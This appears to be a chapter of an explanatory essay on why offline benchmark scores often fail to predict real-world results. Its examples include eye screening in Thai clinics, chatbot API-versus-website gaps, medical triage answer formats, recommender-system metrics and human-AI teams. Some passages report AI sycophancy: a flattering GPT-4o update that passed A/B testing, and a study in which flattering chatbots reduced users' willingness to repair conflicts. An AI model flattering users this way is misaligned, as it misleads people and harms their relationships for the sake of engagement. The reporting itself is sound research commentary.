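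That doesn't explain the pedestrian result, because the researchers scored pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the depth map had improved. But the detector had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the distant ones now looked noisier, which apparently made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues left the distant pedestrians out of training, the more accurate depth model gave better results, as one would expect. Its score of 34.20 was still only about the same as the 34.42 that the other depth model had achieved with the original training.

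The losses in car detection are small, about one point, though they also appeared with a second type of detector. That detector's pedestrian scores hardly changed in 3D but fell by about two points when the researchers scored positions seen from above. The last column of the table shows that perfect depth would have helped every detector a great deal. Better components usually improve a system, but a developer can't be sure without testing the system again.

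### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The rooms, cameras, internet connections and rules around a model are also components of the system. Google learned this when it took a model for detecting diabetic retinopathy to Thailand. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists.

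For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) interviewed and observed nurses at 11 clinics. The nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an eye doctor elsewhere. Most felt able to tell whether an eye was diseased but not how severely. They typically emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and got results one to two weeks later. The whole process could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's model identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in ten minutes.

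The model did not grade images below a certain quality, which was a sensible precaution because a blur or dark patch might hide signs of disease. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Even if it graded 90% of the rest correctly, that was at most about 72% of all the images the nurses took.

Under the study's original rules, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed the eye was healthy and the trip unnecessary, and some lost time retaking or editing images.

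The internet connection caused further delays because the model ran on remote computers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. If a nurse takes one picture of each eye and they upload one at a time, a clinic can process at most 20 to 30 patients an hour, however fast the model is. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

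A test set of good photographs would have revealed none of this. Developers can even raise a model's accuracy by making it reject more of the difficult images if the score excludes rejected images, as many scores do. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, cites an earlier survey of research in poorer countries in which about 31 studies of AI eye screening had excluded ungradable images from their results.

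Some of the problems were fairly easy to fix. During the study, the team changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed each rejected image and the patient's records before the patient had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). When the system worked, nurses could immediately refer patients with signs of disease. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

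Later results from Thailand were much better than the early news coverage might suggest. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients screened at nine sites in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked the same images detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The model's overall accuracy was 94.7%, close to the laboratory figure.

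The sites referred 31.5% of the patients. That figure includes patients with poor eyesight, ungradable images or signs of disease, so it doesn't show how many trips the quality rule caused. The trial also excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

The model has kept its accuracy in routine use elsewhere. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) had US eye doctors grade about 1% of the photographs from patients screened at 45 sites in southern India. The model detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest. Google has since licensed it to partners who aim to carry out six million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years.

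The model's accuracy was therefore not the main obstacle in Thailand. Screening protects a patient's sight only if the patient gets a result and then reaches a doctor who can treat the disease. The 2025 review found that patients were more likely to attend their referral appointments after AI screening. But most of the studies it covers lack data on ungradable images, so we don't know how many patients dropped out before getting a result.

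### The same chatbot through two interfaces

Researchers usually test chatbots through an API, or programming interface, rather than the website that the public uses, because an API is faster and cheaper and lets them control the settings. But the website adds hidden instructions, safety filters, memory, web search and other software that outsiders can't inspect.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues measured how much this matters in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (September 2026). They compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest available API models on nine benchmarks. Six tested general knowledge and reasoning, and the researchers cut these six benchmarks from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three tested social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy. The sycophancy test used pairs of posts in which the writer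 asks whether they behaved badly, with the moral roles reversed in one post. A model that sides with the writer both times is being sycophantic.

The team put every question to both the website and the API five times between March and May 2026. They sent it to the two within seconds of each other, so that a model update could not explain a difference. Each website query started in a new browser with no chat history. The researchers switched off personalisation and tools such as web search. Where they couldn't switch off search in Gemini, they told it not to search. They graded all the answers in the same way.

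All seven systems scored higher through the API than on the websites, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for the "thinking" version of Gemini 3 Flash to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For comparison, two versions of GPT tested through the API differed by 4.5 points on average. The websites were also less consistent. When the team repeated a question, the two answers were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the websites and 96.9% through the API.

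Some individual gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher on the sycophancy test through the API than on the website, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Other scores were higher on the website. On the bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%), so a buyer who chose between them by API score would have picked the one that did worse in the product.

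Wang and colleagues also ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by website score. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.96 on the factual test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%. Chance may explain much of that low figure. The shortened general benchmarks have about 140 questions each on average, so a four-point range is only five or six questions, and small random differences could reorder the systems even without a change of interface.

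The team tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions. This made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average gap between their scores on a benchmark, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five systems with available instructions. Changing how randomly the model chose its words had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight tests, and changing how long it could reason had a significant effect in only one of eight.

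The cause therefore remains unknown. The companies don't disclose whether their websites and APIs use the same version of the model. Some may use different versions, in which case the software around the model would not be the cause. A typical user's loss also isn't necessarily 3.4 points, because most people leave memory and web search on, which could make the answers better or worse, and ask for help with their own problems instead of exam questions. An API score is still good evidence about the API, but claims about ChatGPT require tests of ChatGPT itself.

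### When the test format causes the failure

Most of the tests so far have made systems look better than they were in use. A test can also make a system look worse, because its instructions and required answer format may cause errors. In *ChatBench*, for example, the single-letter answer format distorted the models' scores.

A dispute about medical advice shows how hard these effects are to separate. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, "under-triaged" 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) then examined how the test had produced that number.

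Ramaswamy and colleagues had described patients to the chatbot and made it choose a letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department now. The chatbot had to rely only on the information in the message, could not ask questions, and had to state its confidence as a number. Only four of the 60 basic cases had D as their single correct answer, two of them asthma attacks and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The researchers ran each of the four in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and gender, which gave 64 answers. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 33 of them, which is the 51.6%. Those 33 included 28 of the 32 asthma answers (88%) and 5 of the 32 diabetes answers (16%).

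Fraile Navarro and colleagues first gave five leading models 17 scenarios of their own, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time under the exam rules and 70.1% when they received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely. The team then changed only the answer format of one asthma case and ran each model 25 times in each format.

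| Times the model recommended emergency care | Forced to choose a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0% to 100% on identical medical facts. An earlier version of the paper argued roughly that the exam format had made safe chatbots look dangerous, a conclusion this result alone might suggest.

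The researchers then replicated the study much more closely and got a different result. They gave six models the 60 original cases, either in the original wording or rewritten in a patient's words with the same facts. A doctor checked the rewritten cases and had eight replaced. The models answered each version either with a letter or in free text, and two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

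| Wording and answer format | Right level of care, all 60 cases | Under-triaged, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time the models scored slightly lower when they answered a patient's words in free text than they did in the original exam format, 78.7% against 81.8%. Across all 60 cases, they did about as well as in the exam format when they answered the original wording in free text, and a little better when they answered the patient's words with a letter. The overall score fell clearly only when the researchers combined the two changes. On the four emergency cases, however, free text raised under-triage from 16.7% to 35.4% even with the original wording.

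A team that had run only one of the experiments would have drawn the wrong general conclusion. The asthma test shows that an answer format alone can cause complete failure. The replication shows that removing the format doesn't generally restore the models' performance, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that it does. The experiments also differed in more than format. The team's own scenarios included a more obvious case of ketoacidosis, and some patient messages left out measurements that the exam version had included.

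The models' free-text answers explain much of the 50%. Every answer the judges scored below D was a C. In the diabetes case without laboratory results, the models typically said that it looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, see a doctor the same day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they scored many of these answers C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D every time.

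Whether such an answer is a failure is still disputed. A doctor on the team reviewed two examples from the emergency cases and considered both safe and C the appropriate level of care. The doctor also doubted that a patient with asthma who can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to an emergency department. But this was only one doctor, who was also a co-author of the paper. One could also argue that the 50% deserves more attention than the 17%, because free text is the format people actually get. A conditional plan works only if the patient reads to the end, owns a meter and acts on the result, and people in the chatbot trials often did not end up using the correct advice they were given.

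The experiment can't show whether the models gave different advice in the two formats or the judges scored similar advice differently, because the models produced new answers for each format. It also doesn't show how ChatGPT Health would have responded, because the product wasn't available in the researchers' region and they used API models instead. Wang and colleagues found that API models can behave differently from the public chatbot. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases in their basic versions. That result is a fairer comparison with the replication's 17% than the 51.6%, which covers all 16 variants of each case.

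None of the formats allowed a second message. In 60% of the free-text answers, the models made their advice to seek urgent care conditional on information they did not have, and in 37% they asked the patient a question that went unanswered. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patients' answers in advance, so that a model can ask for missing information before its advice is scored.

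## Do offline metrics predict how users respond to search and recommendations?

A company can score a new version of its search engine or recommendation feed on recorded data, then show that version to some of its visitors. Comparing the results directly tests whether the score predicted how visitors responded, which researchers can seldom do for a medical model. Search also has the longest history of such tests. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace research on search to the 1950s and the foundations of today's recommender systems to the 1990s. The two fields share many algorithms and metrics. They differ mainly in that a searcher types a query, while a recommender has to infer what someone wants from their past behavior.

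### Test collections and the people who search

A test collection contains documents, queries, and a record of which documents human assessors judged relevant to each query. Cyril Cleverdon developed the method at Cranfield in England in the 1960s, using research papers on aeronautics, and the US government's TREC conferences have applied it to much larger collections since 1992. The judgments stay fixed, so a researcher can run a new engine on all the queries in one batch and score it without recruiting anyone.

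A common metric is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list:

DCG = sum of gain / log₂(1 + position)

NDCG divides a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible order. Suppose two documents are relevant, each with a gain of 1, and an engine ranks them first and third. The DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Ranking them first and second would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5/1.63, or 0.92.

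Around 2000, William Hersh, Andrew Turpin and colleagues tested whether a search engine that scores better on a test collection also helps people search. They found a way of weighting words that clearly outscored a standard engine, then gave both engines to people who had to find as many different answers to a question as they could. The searchers did no better with the improved engine. When Turpin and Hersh looked for the reason in 2001, they found that the improved engine still ranked relevant documents higher for the queries that searchers typed themselves. But people using the weaker engine most likely found relevant documents further down the list and used those.

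In 2006 Turpin and Falk Scholer tried simpler tasks. They gave people result lists whose mean average precision, another metric that rewards relevant documents near the top, ranged from 55% to 95%. The score had no significant relationship with how long people took to find one relevant document, and only a weak one with how many they found in five minutes. All these searchers were working on assigned topics and had a reason to keep reading. Shoppers who can leave for another site may be less patient, so poor ranking could have a larger effect on a shop than it had on these searchers.

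### Logs contain no response to what nobody saw

Researchers usually test recommenders offline, using logs of past behaviour. They hide some of the clicks or purchases and check whether the system would have recommended those items. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls offline evaluation the dominant approach in the field, although live tests are more realistic, and notes that most academics have no access to them.

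The main flaw in offline tests is that the log only records how people responded to items that the old system showed them or that they found themselves. Suppose a shop has always shown a customer kettles, and a new recommender suggests a teapot the customer would have loved. The test counts the teapot as a mistake because the log has no purchase of it, while another kettle may score well. The same bias favours popular items, which have many clicks partly because the site showed them to many people.

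In the best-known example, from a Swiss news site, recommending the most popular stories performed best on recorded data and worst with live readers (*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, 2014). Recommenders that profiled readers as they moved from story to story raised the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click) by up to 35%. Readers had probably already seen the popular stories or would have found them without help. Hidasi and Czapp point out in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) that a system that predicted behaviour perfectly would recommend exactly what people were going to choose anyway.

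One remedy is to give less credit for popular items and to test only on events that happened after the ones the system used. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, tried this with five live services, including a pet store and a video site. They ran five versions of a recommender on each for 18 days and checked whether the version with the best offline recall also got the most clicks. With the usual form of recall, it did 12.86% of the time, less than the 20% expected from choosing at random. With the adjusted form, it did 34.29% of the time.

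Those percentages are less precise than they look. They match 9 and 24 correct picks out of 70 (14 recommendation list lengths at each of the five services), and results for different list lengths at the same service are hardly independent. The researchers also chose the strength of the popularity penalty after seeing which one worked best. The adjustment probably helps, but the best version still picked the wrong recommender about two times in three.

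Careless test design also causes errors. To save computing time, some researchers rank the correct item against only 100 randomly chosen others instead of the whole catalogue. Hidasi and Czapp calculate that an item that truly ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 has a better than 90% chance of reaching the top 20 in such a test. Other researchers split the data in ways that let a system learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared offline tests on sparse and dense data and concluded that commonly observed differences between models may be due as much to the evaluation protocol as to the models.

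### Reweighting the log

A log can still answer questions about a new system if the old one made some of its choices at random and recorded the probability of each. A recommender's "policy" is the set of probabilities with which it shows each item to a given user. If the new policy would show an item three times as often as the old one did, each recorded response to that item should count three times. This is importance weighting:

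estimated reward = average of [reward × (new policy's probability ÷ old policy's probability)]

Suppose a news site recommends one of three articles on each of 1,000 visits, and a click counts as a reward of 1.

| | Football | Politics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy's probability | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Times shown | 800 | 150 | 50 |
| Clicks | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| New policy's probability | 10% | 30% | 60% |
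| Weight (new ÷ old) | 0.125 | 2 | 12 |
| Weighted clicks | 5 | 30 | 120 |

The old policy got 65 clicks, a rate of 6.5%. The weighted clicks add up to 155, so the new policy's estimated click rate is 15.5%, more than double, although nobody has used that policy yet. The method needs no model of what readers like, and over many such logs its estimates would average out to the new policy's true click rate.

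The estimate from any single log can be far off, however. Each click on the science article counts twelve times, so if there had been six such clicks instead of ten, the estimate would have been 10.7%. Suppose the old policy had shown the science article only once in 1,000 visits, showing politics more often instead. A click on the science article would then count 600 times, and the estimate would be about 63.5% if that one reader clicked and about 3.5% if they did not. If the old policy had never shown the article, the log would contain no information about it.

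Real recommenders constantly have this problem because they choose whole lists. A shop can pick and order five products out of 100 in about nine billion ways, so the old system will have shown almost none of the lists the new one would choose. The usual response is to cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces a bias. With a cap of 3 in the news example, the ten science clicks count for 30 instead of 120, and the estimate falls to 6.5%, the same as the old policy's rate. The cap removes the new policy's whole advantage because that advantage came from showing something the old policy rarely showed.

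In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) looked for a workable cap at the advertising company Criteo. To detect a 1% improvement in one real case, the cap had to be below about 100 to keep the noise down, but above 10²³ to guarantee that the bias was small enough.

They therefore tried to estimate what the cap removes. The simplest way is to divide by the sum of the capped weights instead of by the number of visits, which assumes that the missing part would have performed like the rest. In the news example this raises the estimate from 6.5% to 11.8%, closer to the true 15.5%.

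That assumption fails if the cap affects some customers more than others. In an example from the paper, 10% of customers are registered and bring in 10 units of reward each under the old policy, while the others bring in 1. A new policy raises the registered customers' reward to 12 and changes nothing for the rest, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the new policy also changes what registered customers see, so the cap removes 30% of their weight and none of the others'. The estimate is 1.8, which is below the old policy's 1.9, so the company would reject a real improvement. Correcting separately for each group of customers gives the right answer in this case.

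Gilotte and colleagues then compared the methods with the results of 39 past A/B tests, covering a few hundred billion recommendations.

| Correction for the capped weights | Correlation with live result | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 64% |
| One correction for everyone | 0.24 | 33% |
| Separate corrections for groups | 0.36 | 28% |
| Separate correction for each display | 0.49 | 16% |

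The margins of error are wide, up to ±0.35 for the first correlation, but the direction is consistent. When even the best method predicted an improvement, it was right only 56% of the time. That isn't good enough to replace live tests, but it may be good enough for choosing what to test live, because a wrong prediction of improvement wastes one test, whereas a good system that fails the offline check never reaches users.

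### Why Booking.com and Amazon reached opposite results

In *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez compare offline gains with business results across many products at the travel site Booking.com, and report that a better model did not necessarily bring more business. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, they examined 23 models that the company had tried to improve and found a correlation of −0.1 between the offline improvement, measured by ROC AUC or a ranking metric, and the change in measures such as the conversion rate (the share of visitors who book).

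With 23 comparisons, the 90% confidence interval around that figure runs from about −0.44 to 0.26, so a modest positive relationship is still possible. Every comparison also started from a model that had already succeeded in a live trial. Offline scores might distinguish good models from terrible ones but not from slightly better ones. Machine learning projects tended to bring Booking.com higher returns than its other successful projects.

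The company's explanations are plausible. Some products had little value left to gain. Two good models also agree most of the time, so few visitors notice a change. In an example from Motohashi's (2019) slides on *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a model is right 80% of the time, and its successor corrects half of the errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases. The two then differ in only about 15% of cases. Some users also seemed to find very accurate predictions unsettling. Offline scores don't measure speed, and in one experiment a response time about 30% longer reduced the site's conversions by about 0.5%.

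Amazon found almost the opposite for product search. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models by interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list and records which model's products the shopper buys. It also computed 36 offline metrics on about two million recent queries. The best metrics, forms of NDCG based on what people had bought, agreed with interleaving on which model was better in 94% of the pairs, and in 97% of the 101 pairs where the interleaving difference was statistically significant.

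Agreement depended heavily on the definition of relevance. It fell to between 62% and 75% of all pairs when the researchers replaced purchases with the estimated probability that a shopper who saw a product would buy it. That label corrects for how often shoppers saw each product, but the live outcome was total units sold, which the simple purchase labels probably matched more closely. Shoppers also type what they want when they search, so the system has less to infer than it does on a home page. The 94% measures how often the metric got the direction right, not whether it predicted the size of the gain.

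A metric can also predict one live outcome correctly and another in the wrong direction. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) report an experiment run on the German shopping site OTTO in 2024. They trained one model that could put more emphasis on clicks or on orders, then tested five settings, each on a random group of users, with about 26.5 million impressions in all. Recall, here the share of clicked items that the model had placed in its top 20, predicted the click-through rate. "Order density", the share of those top-20 clicked items that people went on to order, predicted how many clicks led to a purchase. Recall multiplied by order density predicted units sold.

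In OTTO's experiment, raising recall by 1% raised clicks by about 0.9% but lowered the share of clicks that led to a purchase by about 0.2%. OTTO still sold more because the extra clicks outweighed the lower conversion. But the five groups used different settings of a single model, so the experiment cannot show that the same metrics would correctly rank five unrelated recommenders, which is the harder problem Booking.com faced.

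The metrics that predict live results can differ even among users of one site. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (Peska and Vojtas, 2020) scored 800 versions of a Czech travel agency's recommender offline and ran 12 of them live. Ranking metrics tracked the live results for new visitors, and too much novelty put them off. Novelty and diversity mattered more for people who had already viewed more tours. Researchers have tried combining such metrics into one forecast, as in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* (Maksai, Garcin and Faltings, 2015), but Kasalický and colleagues note that this work produced no universal formula.

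### Diminishing returns in simulation

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Krauth, Dean and colleagues at Berkeley tested eleven recommenders in six artificial environments. They simulated the users so they could vary one condition at a time. In one environment, users came to like a topic more as they saw more of it, but got bored if it appeared too often in a short time. Offline scores predicted users' average ratings in all six environments, but past a certain point, further offline gains improved the ratings very little.

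Some recommenders did much better than their offline scores predicted. In the changing environment, one that always recommended the highest-rated items scored about the same offline as random choice, but earned much higher ratings from users. It kept showing the same topics until users grew to like them. When users' tastes were fixed, its advantage disappeared. No test on old data could have revealed this advantage, because it came from the recommender changing users' tastes.

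The positive correlations come from unusually clean data. Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings uniformly at random, which removes the bias that made the swissinfo.ch comparison unreliable. Their simulations therefore show that offline metrics can work when the logged data is unbiased, which is rare in practice.

Diminishing returns appear in practice. Netflix paid a million dollars in 2009 for an algorithm that predicted film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. According to *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), it was unclear whether the extra business would justify the engineering work needed to run the winning entry at full scale.

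Companies can learn from past live tests how large an offline gain must be before it is likely to improve live results. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (2023) considers a 0.3% rise in NDCG a promising sign of a significant increase in bookings. Making the old model 50% larger would have raised NDCG by only 0.05% to 0.1%. A threshold learned for one part of a system may not apply to another part. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) studied an advertising system that first gathers candidates by several routes and then narrows them down, and found that offline metrics generally tracked revenue better at the second stage.

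### Do A/B tests settle the matter?

An A/B test avoids the main flaw of logged data because it measures real responses to the new system, but it is slow and expensive. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) explains that detecting a small effect can take millions of users and several weeks, so companies use offline scores to discard most candidates and test only a few live. Companies therefore don't learn whether users would have responded better to a candidate they discarded.

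Live tests can also pick the wrong winner by chance. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) shows that they can do so more often than an offline comparison, even though they estimate each system's performance more accurately. The reason is in the formula for the noise in a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

In an A/B test, different people see each system, so the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4. An offline comparison scores both systems on the same log, so an unusual group of users affects both estimates in the same way. Suppose each offline estimate has a standard error of 2, but their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The difference then has a standard error of about 0.9, so the offline comparison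 is better at choosing between the systems even though its individual estimates are noisier. Sharing a log reduces only random error. If the log favours one system, the offline comparison will consistently overrate that system.

Testing on more users would solve the noise problem, but not the problem of what to measure. Hidasi and Czapp describe even an A/B test as an approximation of the recommender's true goal, limited to what a company can measure. Booking.com once built a model that recommended hotels very similar to the one a user was viewing. People clicked, presumably to compare them, and then had so many near-identical options that fewer of them booked. The model would have looked successful in a test that counted only clicks, but Booking.com noticed the problem because it also measured bookings.

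OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also did well in its A/B test before the company withdrew it. The test had already shown that people liked the replies, and running it on ten times as many people would only have made that estimate more precise.

Research on social media has found a similar conflict between what holds people's attention and what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about posts chosen by the site's engagement-based ranking and posts in chronological order. The engagement-based ranking amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by stated preference reduced the hostility but may have shown people more posts from their own political side.

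For chatbots, the clearest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which reports randomised experiments with 1,604 people. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured intentions soon after the conversation, so they don't show what happened to the relationships. But if people act on their intention to use the chatbot again, even a months-long A/B test that counted return visits would favour the flattering chatbot.

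## Does a more accurate model lead to better human decisions and work?

People can ignore a film recommendation without harm. A doctor, moderator or programmer who gets advice from a model has to decide whether it is right, and accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice can do harm. The value of the advice therefore depends on the model's accuracy, how often the person and the model make different mistakes, and how well the person can tell which of them is right.

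Suppose a moderator at the newspaper judges 90 of every 100 comments correctly, and so does the filter. If both get the same ten comments wrong, they never disagree and the filter's advice changes nothing. If they get different comments wrong, they are both right about 80 and disagree about 20. Each comment is either abusive or harmless, so one of them is right about each of the 20. If p is the share of disagreements that the moderator settles correctly, then:

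team accuracy = 80% + 20% × p

A moderator who always knew when to trust the filter over their own judgment would get every decision right. One who settled disagreements with the filter by tossing a coin would be right 90% of the time, no better than without the filter. One who settled every disagreement the wrong way would be right 80% of the time.

### A less accurate filter can make a better team

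A newspaper's moderators rarely have time to check every decision its comment filter makes. Suppose they accept the filter's high-confidence answers and judge the remaining comments themselves. The newspaper can choose between two filters, each of which gives high-confidence answers for 70 of every 100 comments.

| Correct answers per 100 comments | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, on the 70 comments it is confident about | 65 | 69 |
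| Filter, on the 30 comments it is unsure about | 25 | 16 |
| Filter alone, in total | 90 | 85 |
| Moderator, on the 30 unsure comments | 27 | 27 |
| Moderator and filter together | 92 | 96 |

Filter A would score higher on any accuracy benchmark, but the moderator makes half as many mistakes with filter B. Filter B does badly on comments where its confidence is low, but this doesn't hurt the newspaper because the moderator never uses those answers.

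Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, make this argument in a more general form. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake costs β. Accepting the model's advice is free, while solving the task oneself costs λ in effort and gives the right answer with probability a. A rational person accepts the advice when the model's confidence is at least

c = a − λ / (1 + β)

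The threshold is 75% for someone who never errs (a = 1) when λ is 0.5 and β is 1. If the penalty for a mistake is five times as large, the threshold rises to about 92%, so the person checks more of the model's answers. Below the threshold, the model's accuracy doesn't affect the result.

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the value of the team's decisions instead of the models' own accuracy, and tested them with simulated users. On hospital records used to predict deaths, accuracy fell slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7%, and the expected value of the decisions rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But expected value depends on how much probability the model gave to the right answer. When the researchers counted only right and wrong decisions, the value fell from 0.80 to 0.765, and it also fell on their other three real datasets. It rose clearly only on artificial data built to illustrate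 the problem. The researchers proved that the most accurate model isn't always the best adviser, but they didn't show that this is common. Real users may also not know how far to trust a model's stated confidence.

### What hundreds of experiments found on average

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare results from different tasks, for example diagnoses and essay marks, the researchers expressed every difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

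People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually helped people, but using only the better of the two would usually have given better results still.

The average combines tasks with very different results. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they created something, such as text or images, it did better by 0.19. Only 34 results involved creation, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI, whereas in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision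 and the person then chose the final answer.

Relative skill mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. With the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting its every answer. With the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who know birds can probably also tell when the AI has identified one wrongly, which corresponds to a high p in the moderator example.

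The comparison is strict. Picking the better of two scores after the experiment favours the one raised more by chance, so the true loss may be a little smaller than the measured loss. Also, if the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital only needs to know whether the doctor does better with the AI than without it.

Most of those experiments used older AI that classifies things. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage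 by hand, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. The pattern does closely match the one from 2024. Generative AI clearly outperformed people at making decisions and did about as well at creating things.

### Why doctors gain less than the model's accuracy suggests

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to identify the mistakes people make when using good advice. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray by itself, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference answers. The AI, which dates from 2019, used only the X-ray.

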